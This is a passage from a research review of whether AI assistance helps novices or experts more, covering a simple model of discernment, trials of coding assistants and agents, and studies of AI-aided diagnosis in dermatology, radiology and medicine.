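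Dang and Nguyen (2026) go further in *Verified, not generated*, arguing that whether AI narrows or widens gaps depends on who has to check its output, work they call the "judgement burden". In the first-year economics course they studied at a British university, a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, quizzes and study guides before students saw them. The materials covered only half of the course, so the researchers could compare exam marks between the two halves and with the previous year's. The share of students scoring below 60% was about 25 percentage points lower than expected, and roughly three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of students.

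This fits the argument but isn't a strong test of it, because no group got the same materials unchecked, and extra study guides might help struggling students whether or not a tutor had checked them. Most of the estimated benefit also came from a fall in marks in the half of the course without the materials, since marks barely rose in the half with them.

### A small model of discernment

A simple model, invented here for illustration, can show how discernment decides who gains. Suppose a question has one right answer. The AI gets it right with probability *a*, and the user would get it right alone with probability *h*. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on questions that the user would also get wrong. When both are right, the user gives the right answer, and when both are wrong, the user gives a wrong one. When exactly one is right, the user picks the right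 answer with probability *d*, which represents discernment. The user's accuracy with the AI is then:

accuracy = *ah* + [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]*d*

The term *ah* is the chance that both are right, and the part in square brackets is the chance that exactly one is.

Suppose a novice is right 30% of the time alone and can't tell good answers from bad, so *h* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5. If the AI is right 80% of the time, both are right on 24% of questions and exactly one is right on 62%. The novice picks the right answer on half of that 62%, which brings the total to 24% + 31% = 55%. The expert in the table below has *h* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.95.

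| How often the AI is right | Novice with AI | Novice's gain (points) | Expert with AI | Expert's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | +25 | 92% | +22 |
| 40% | 35% | +5 | 79% | +9 |
| 20% | 25% | −5 | 73% | +3 |

With the best of these AIs, the novice gains slightly more than the expert, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 37. With the worst, the novice does worse than with no help, the expert still gains a little, and the gap widens to 48 points. With both people's skills unchanged, the effect switches from compression to amplification when the AI's accuracy falls below about 64%.

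Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer:

gain = *a*(1 − *h*)*d* − *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

The first term is how often the AI's advice corrects a user's mistake, and the second is how often it leads the user to give up a right answer. A novice makes more mistakes, so a good AI helps them a lot. An expert has more right answers to lose but rarely gives one up. The expert in this example would benefit from any AI that is right more than about 11% of the time. The novice, who chooses at random, benefits only if the AI is right more often than they are.

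In the model, someone can also have little knowledge but good discernment. If the novice had the expert's *d* of 0.95, an AI that is right 80% of the time would raise their accuracy from 30% to 83%, a far larger gain than the expert's. This matches Anand and Idan's finding that beginners gained most when they were good at checking the AI. Such people are probably more common where mistakes are easy to see, as when a cake fails to rise, than where they are hard to see, as when the owner of a struggling shop may never find out whether a discount was a mistake.

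The Kenyan result fits the model less well. Weak performers did worse with the AI, which in the model means either that its advice was worse than their own judgement or that they picked bad suggestions more often than chance would. Picking badly is plausible, since advice to cut prices or advertise more sounds sensible for almost any business. But the owners were choosing among about two dozen suggestions of varying value, not between one right answer and one wrong one.

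### Over-trust, effort and shared errors

If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand in the brand case, then *a* = 0 and accuracy with the AI is just *h* times *d*. Consultants as discerning as the expert in the example would have dropped from 84.5% to about 80%. The actual figures of 70.6% and 60% imply *d* values of about 0.84 and 0.71. That means between a sixth and nearly a third of the people who would have found the right answer gave it up or never looked for it, so being good at a job does not guarantee being good at spotting an AI's convincing mistakes.

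A single number for discernment also doesn't distinguish between accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones. Someone who trusts the AI completely accepts every answer, right or wrong, so their accuracy is *a*, whatever they know. An AI that is right 60% of the time would then raise the novice's accuracy from 30% to 60% and lower the expert's from 70% to 60%. Something like this may have happened in Choi and Schwarcz's study of law school exams, as described by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, where AI helped the weakest students do much better but the strongest did worse with it. Over-trust can therefore produce compression too, partly by making the best performers worse.

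The model also assumes that people think as hard about a question with the AI as without it. Consultants in the control group spent about 38 minutes on the brand case. Those with GPT-4 spent 18% less time, and those who also had the training spent 30% less and made the most mistakes. Faster writing probably accounts for some of the time saved, but less careful reading of the interview notes would explain a lot. Mollick describes another experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI became lazy and careless.

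People who can tell good advice from bad can easily lose the benefit of that skill if they put in less effort themselves. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the expert in the example should gain 9 percentage points. But if having the AI makes them think less hard, and their own accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, they end up at 67.5%, slightly below the 70% they would have reached without it.

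An AI that learned from human writing may also fail on the same hard questions as people. In the extreme case, an AI that is right 80% of the time would correctly answer every question the expert can, plus only another 10% of all questions. This would shrink the expert's gain from 22 points to 9.5. The novice's gain would stay at 25, because someone who picks at random always ends up halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's. Shared errors therefore tend to narrow the gap between novices and experts. The jagged frontier tends to widen it if AI fails at things experts find easy, because experts can then catch its mistakes while using it for what they find hard.

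### When the AI is almost always right

The model can be misleading if we keep *d* fixed as the AI improves. Even with a perfect AI, the novice in the example would be right only 65% of the time, because they would still reject half of the answers they would not have reached themselves. Real people would probably notice that the AI was nearly always right and start accepting its answers.

Someone who accepts every AI answer has an accuracy of *a*. Perfect discernment adds *h*(1 − *a*), the chance that the AI is wrong and the user is right. For the expert, this is 14 points when the AI is right 80% of the time but only 0.7 points when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, a novice who simply trusts the AI does almost as well as the most careful expert. The gap between novices and experts should therefore close on tasks where AI becomes highly reliable, provided that people know which tasks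 those are. On a jagged frontier, an AI's record on one kind of task is poor evidence about another.

An AI that is highly reliable on single questions may still not be reliable enough for a long piece of work. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If the user catches and fixes half of its mistakes along the way, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to about 61%.

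## Do beginners or experienced programmers gain more?

Less experienced programmers probably gained more from early AI coding assistants, but the results for coding agents are more mixed. The first popular assistants, from 2022, only completed the line or function a developer was typing. Agents, which spread in 2025, take an instruction, read the project's files, write and run code, and try to fix their own errors. Programming is a good test of how much a user's own skill still matters as AI does more of the work, because writing software involves many steps and one mistake can break the whole program.

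### Tools that complete the code

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, on 95 freelance programmers in the spring of 2022. They timed how long the programmers took to write a small JavaScript web server that passed twelve automatic tests. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 56%. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

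Programmers with less experience saved more time. Each extra year of experience reduced the saving by about eight minutes, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.06). There is stronger evidence (p = 0.02) that people who spent more hours a day coding also saved more, so two reasonable measures of practice give opposite results. The trial also included few if any beginners, since the job advert asked for experienced JavaScript engineers and participants had been coding for six years on average.

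*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of Copilot in developers' ordinary work rather than on a set exercise. The trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, and randomly assigned who got Copilot or who got it first. Using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

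Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Developers who had worked there for less than the median time, which was between two and four years, raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure. Those who had worked there longer raised it by 8% to 13%. A comparison of junior and senior roles showed a similar pattern, but none of these differences in output was statistically significant.

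The evidence is clearer on the effect of Microsoft offering developers Copilot, whether or not they used it. In the first 29 weeks, the offer raised the number of pull requests by 15% among newer developers and lowered it by 5% among longer-serving ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Some of this difference may arise because more of the newer developers used Copilot. By the end of the study, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of the others, and they were also more likely to keep using it. The offer therefore seems to have helped newer developers more, but it is less certain that they gained more from each hour of use.

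A much larger study, of code from about 170,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, suggests the opposite. *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), a summary from Corvinus University of Budapest, reports that novices used AI most but senior developers made nearly all the productivity gains. The study did not assign AI at random, so the senior developers who took it up may have been getting more productive anyway. Beginners may also use GitHub for practice, and finishing an exercise faster may not lead them to contribute more code.

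### Experts on code they know well

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 expert developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were public and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

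Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with counting pull requests. A developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests and seem more productive, but splitting the work wouldn't affect how long a task took from start to finish.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Participants in the earlier Copilot trial, by contrast, underestimated the measured gain, guessing that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%.

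Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI perform worse.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
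- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The trial was too small to test these explanations separately. But together they suggest that checking the AI's answers takes time that the simple model of discernment leaves out. An expert who spots every mistake still has to write the request, read the answer and throw away the bad code. For code the expert could write quickly, this can take longer than doing the work by hand.

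The trial had no beginners, so we can't learn from it whether they would have gained more. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings for people working on new projects or on code they don't know. Expert programmers who join an unfamiliar project are novices at it in some respects, and may gain more from AI there than on a project they know well.

### Why newer estimates are hard to make

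METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial underestimated how much.

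The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

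Measuring time had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A task that takes an agent an hour may take only ten minutes of the developer's attention.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers with an average of 12 years' programming experience between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for jobs that would be slow by hand but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

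Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent believed AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### From suggestions to agents

A developer using code completion still writes the program and accepts or rejects small suggestions, while one using an agent describes what they want and then judges a much larger piece of work. Agents could help beginners by writing code that beginners don't know how to write. But they could also help experts, who are better at dividing a project into parts and noticing when a part is wrong.

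Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. The newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. With code completion, less experienced workers had been more likely to accept suggestions. Cursor adds in its own summary of the study that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding and appeared more proficient with agents.

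But how often developers accept an agent's code is a poor measure of how much they gain. Experienced developers may accept more because their clearer requests produce better code, but they may also give the agent easier work or have lower standards for a first draft.

In Microsoft's Copilot trial of 2022 and 2023, junior developers were slightly more likely than senior ones to take up the tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed the company's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. This time, compared with mid-level engineers, junior engineers had about 13% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI, and engineers one level above the middle had about 22% higher odds. One engineer in a company survey thought agents suited senior developers, who can break work into small pieces and check the results.

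The gains followed a different pattern from the adoption rates. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have without the agents. To find out who gained most, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with an agent to the same engineer's weeks without one. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. The increase was larger for junior engineers and senior managers. It was also larger for people who had been at Microsoft for a short or long time than for those in between.

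If that pattern is real, agents narrow the gap between junior and mid-level engineers but widen the gap between mid-level and the most senior engineers. But engineers may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier, and first-year engineers would improve anyway. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared generations of tools among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved batches of changes to code, rose by about 40% with code completion, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work unsupervised. The increases were larger for less active developers, which suggests that the tools narrow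 the gap between beginners and experienced programmers but doesn't establish it. A veteran who now writes little code also counts as less active, and the same number of extra commits is a larger percentage increase for someone who started with few.

### Writing code is only part of the job

Much of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study never became finished software. Commits rose by 180%, but releases of new versions rose by only 30%. The proposed reason is that people still have to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when to release it. If they can't do this much faster than before, code piles up at the review stage.

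Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without more human work to go with it. We can see what 0.25 means in a simplified version with a single stage, where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the amount of effective human review, and both count equally:

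finished software = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *C* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to only 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26.

Suppose that a novice starts with 1 of each and an expert with 2 of each. Without AI, the novice produces 1 and the expert 2. With unlimited code, they produce 1.26 and 2.52. The expert still produces twice as much, and the absolute gap has grown by about a quarter. As in Benzell and Myers' model, the expert keeps an advantage when AI takes over only part of the job.

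The quality of the code matters too, because someone has to maintain it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compares public projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up a lot at first, but the gain faded. The code remained more complex and continued to trigger more automatic warnings. At Microsoft, the gains with newer agents from 2026 did not clearly fade over four months.

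In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that agents helped people finish a first programming task but left them with a weaker understanding of their own code and did not prepare them to extend it without an agent. People who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. A beginner may therefore have a working program but get stuck when it needs a change the agent can't make.

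### Who succeeds with an agent?

Anthropic's study of its agent, Claude Code, comes closest to a large comparison of novices and experts using agents. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

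Anthropic also used the model to judge whether users achieved their goals. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also solid evidence, such as code that passed its tests, a commit that matched the task or the user confirming that it worked. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work and subject, a similar estimated value and the same broad type of user (in a software job or not).

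| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

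Some sessions ran into trouble, meaning they showed clear signs that something went wrong, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. In these sessions, novices were much less likely to recover and much more likely to give up. But the groups often got stuck on different problems. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, and comparing sessions of similar value only partly corrects for this difference.

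Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels. Intermediate users had nearly twice the verified success rate of novices, while experts' rate was only about five points higher than that of intermediate users. This suggests that someone with a working knowledge of the problem can use an agent nearly as well as a specialist.

Having a software job made even less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they more often tell Claude that it has done what they wanted.

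The expertise ratings are a weak point because the model rated both expertise and success from the same conversation, so one rating may have affected the other. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, a competent user may seem confused and get a low expertise rating. Skilled programmers are also more likely to write tests and commit their work, which makes their successes easier to verify. That may be one reason experts were about twice as likely as novices to have a verified success, but only about 1.2 times as likely to have at least a partial success.

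### How much does the agent add?

Anthropic's study can show who succeeds with an agent, but not who gains most from it, because it has no group working without AI.

Anthropic's data are consistent with either novices or experts gaining more from Claude Code, depending on how often each group would have succeeded without an agent. Suppose novices would never have reached verified success on these tasks without one. Claude Code would then have raised their rate from 0% to 15%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Experts succeeded 33% of the time with Claude Code, so they gained 8 points if their rate without an agent would have been 25%, and 23 points if it would have been 10%. The 25% and 10% are invented for illustration.

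Trials that measure time saved can't easily fill this gap, because someone who can't program at all can't finish the task without AI and so has no completion time to compare. Peng and colleagues' figures of 71 and 161 minutes cover only the people who finished. A trial that includes real beginners would have to measure whether they succeed within a fixed time, or how good their programs are.

Estimating how long the finished work would have taken by hand doesn't solve the problem either. Epoch AI, a research group that made such estimates from records of coding work, points out that they give only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI people would have built less or built something different. The problem is worst for novices. If a shop owner uses an agent to build a stock-tracking program that would have taken a professional three weeks, the agent has not saved the owner three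 weeks, because the owner would never have written the program. The gain is what the program is worth to the shop, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

Novices who choose to use a coding agent like Claude Code are probably keener and more comfortable with computers than most people, so the average beginner might succeed less than 15% of the time.

### Will the gap shrink as agents do more alone?

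In early 2026, Claude Code users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Knowing how to write code was therefore becoming less important, but knowing what the code should do still mattered a great deal. Expertise would hardly matter if an agent could turn any vague request into exactly the program the user needed, but Claude Code was still some way from that.

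Agents also did more work on their own for experts. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work, since among similar sessions each step up the expertise scale went with only 9% more actions. But the gap suggests that agents' ability to work alone for longer may help experts first, because experts are better at giving instructions an agent can follow for a long time without going wrong.

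The trend over time doesn't settle which group gains more. Success rates rose over the seven months both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same. The estimated value of the average task also rose by 27%, so people may have used better models to attempt harder tasks. If everyone keeps attempting harder tasks, the gap can stay the same even while the least skilled users build things they could not have built before.

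Tracking how the gap between novices and experts changes would be more informative than measuring the gap between occupations. Anthropic suggests that if expertise starts to matter less, models are probably beginning to provide the judgement that now comes from users. These data end in April 2026, and newer models can work alone for longer, so this may already be happening.

The gap will probably close on some tasks well before others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in their review that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones is mixed. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: need for specialist knowledge, unclear goals, interdependent parts, and amount of context required. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks.

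Agents can increasingly deal with three of these features. They can use programming languages, read a whole project for context, and run tests to see whether a change has broken something elsewhere. An unclear goal is harder to deal with because the missing information may be only in the user's head. A beginner who wants a simple game can see at once whether it works and ask for changes, but one who wants payroll software may not know which tax rules it must follow, and could use it for months before noticing that it pays people the wrong amount.

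## Do junior or senior doctors gain more?

Less experienced doctors have usually gained more from AI that reads medical images, but among professional radiologists, years of experience did not predict who benefited. Language models can improve the diagnoses of both junior and senior doctors, but the trials are too small to show which group improves more. In many of these studies, doctors working with an AI did worse than the AI alone.

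### Skin lesions and mammograms

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked doctors to diagnose skin lesions from images, with and without an AI. *Man, Machine, or Both?* recounts that doctors and AI together did better than either alone, and that the least experienced doctors gained most. But wrong advice from the AI misled doctors at every level of experience.

Later studies also found larger gains for people with less training. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 review, pooled 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations. AI helped clinicians at all levels, but helped dermatologists least and non-dermatologists, such as family doctors, most. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a test of an AI called PanDerm with 41 clinicians. Accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent, 12% among those in the middle and 6% among the most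 competent. Overall, clinicians were right 69% of the time without PanDerm and 80% with it, while PanDerm alone was right 81%. If most clinicians end up near the AI's own accuracy, those who started lowest will gain most, as weak writers did when they handed in ChatGPT's text.

Accuracy combines sensitivity, the share of cancers that a doctor catches, with specificity, the share of healthy cases that the doctor correctly clears. Each matters separately to patients. The table gives sensitivity for skin cancer, from *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, and for breast cancer, from a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*. Residents are doctors still training in a specialty, and consultants have finished that training.

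| Readers | Cancers caught without AI | Cancers caught with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: generalists | 64.6% | 92.5% |
| Skin: expert dermatologists | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Mammograms: junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Mammograms: senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Mammograms: consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

With AI, the generalists caught a larger share of skin cancers than the experts. But their specificity fell by 6.3 percentage points, while the experts' specificity held steady or improved. If 20 out of 1,000 lesions were cancerous, the generalists would catch about 6 more cancers with AI and raise about 60 more false alarms. The extra cancers caught may well justify the false alarms, but part of the generalists' gain came from calling more lesions suspicious rather than from better distinguishing cancerous lesions from harmless ones. The skin studies were also experiments on selected images,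 so we don't know whether the gains would be as large in a clinic.

In the mammogram results, senior residents gained most, so the benefit didn't steadily rise or fall with seniority. The consultants' small improvement could be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compares readers by experience in 13 studies, and several suggest that less experienced readers benefit more. But many of these studies provide weaker evidence than the mammogram results because they had only one reader at a given level, so one unusually good or bad doctor could decide the result.

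Part of the difference may come from how readily clinicians change their minds. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* cites earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they felt sure, while inexperienced ones more often accepted advice that contradicted their first decision. A good AI can therefore improve inexperienced clinicians' decisions more, but they are also more likely to be misled by a bad one.

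### Years of experience among radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists used chest X-rays from 324 past cases to estimate how likely patients were to have various conditions. They saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

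Some radiologists did improve and others got worse. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from 140 of the participants and found that none of three characteristics reliably predicted who gained: having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, or having used AI tools before.

Yu and colleagues also combined the three characteristics to predict each radiologist's gain. Radiologists with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09 points on an error scale of 0 to 100, and those with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, but experience did not explain the differences. Each group's average is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still make a modest difference.

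Low accuracy without AI did not reliably predict larger gains either. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' starting accuracy and improvement on the same cases, the weakest radiologists seemed to gain clearly more. With separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The apparent narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger radiologists had come largely from regression to the mean.

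*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a newer analysis of data from all 227 radiologists, found that gains from AI varied with both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. The average gain was 0.52 percentage points. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

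Martin's analysis of accuracy alone partly hid the larger gains of less accurate radiologists, because the more accurate ones also tended to be better calibrated. This fits the earlier model of discernment, in which people gain most if they make many mistakes but can tell when to trust the AI. The evidence on calibration is fairly weak, though, because the link could be due to chance under some other reasonable measures of confidence.

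The skin studies and the radiology experiment may be consistent. The skin studies compare specialists with people who have little training in dermatology, while everyone in the radiology experiment was a professional radiologist. AI could help untrained people much more than trained ones, even if another ten years of practice makes little difference to how much it helps someone already trained.

### Why a more accurate AI did not help

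When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists still gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a separate experiment on AI advice.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why radiologists gained nothing on average, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough should still do better than without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for another mistake. They found that radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both readings came from the same X-ray.

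Their model describes how someone combines the two sources, using the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present:

log odds with AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from own reading)

An ideal radiologist would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists had a *d* close to 1 and a smaller *b*, and they treated all of the AI's evidence as new.

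In an invented example, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's reading, taken alone, also favours pneumonia by a factor of 4. If that reading rests on something the radiologist missed, the right odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If it rests only on the same shadow, the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who assumes the evidence is new but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%. That estimate is too low if the AI's evidence is new and too high if it isn't.

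The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when its estimate was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident without it that a condition was absent less accurate. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and grew by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. The AI was that far off in only 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 where it was close.

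Clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. The AI in their study was based on a 2019 design and gave only probabilities. Radiologists might find it easier to judge whether an AI's evidence was new to them if the system also showed what its predictions were based on.

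### Diagnosis with language models

A language model can explain its reasoning and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to use. The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found little benefit. In late 2023, 50 US doctors each had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4.

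The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated gain was 3 percentage points for the 24 residents and 0.5 points for the 26 attendings, who had finished their training. But the residents' true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 11 points, so we can't tell from this trial which group benefited more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one.

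GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly with a carefully written prompt. The doctors may have asked it worse questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up with a version of GPT-4 set up to work through a case with the doctor. Doctors who used it scored 82% or 85%, depending on how they worked with it, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 90%.

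A kidney disease trial with a newer model, GPT-5, shows more clearly that some of the benefit is lost when doctors use the AI's suggestions. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, for *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5's suggestions and in 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

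Doctors in the AI group ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They answered each case first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. When the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, doctors corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. They abandoned only one of 69 initially correct answers after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that the benefit did not differ significantly with experience or qualifications, but their trial included only 11 residents and they had not designed it to detect such differences. The control group had no other resources, so the gain of 20 percentage points is probably larger than it would have been if that group had used a search engine.

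In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a Chinese study, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 27 intermediate and 15 senior doctors to diagnose 40 written cases of rare bone and muscle diseases before and after reading an AI's suggestions. The AI alone was right in 90% of cases. Both groups of doctors improved a lot after reading its suggestions.

| Measure | Intermediate doctors | Senior doctors |
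|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, before and after AI | 42.2% to 68.8% | 58.7% to 83.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| Odds of a correct diagnosis multiplied by | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses removed | 46% | 60% |

The intermediate doctors gained slightly more in percentage points, but the senior doctors gained more by the other two measures. It is unclear which group benefits more, because the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The study also had no control group, and doctors saw the same cases twice in one day, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

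### Trainees, students and doctors in poorer countries

Trainees using AI can match unaided specialists. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* reports that a language model raised the share of brain tumours that residents included in their top three diagnoses from 62.5% to 81.1%. Qualified radiologists scored 80.7% without it. They may also improve with the model, so the result doesn't show that residents would match them if both used it.

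Medical students are closer to novices. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model chose correctly, while nobody in the control group did. The overall gain of 45 percentage points is far larger than the 2 points in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the cases, scoring and AI models all differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the students' inexperience.

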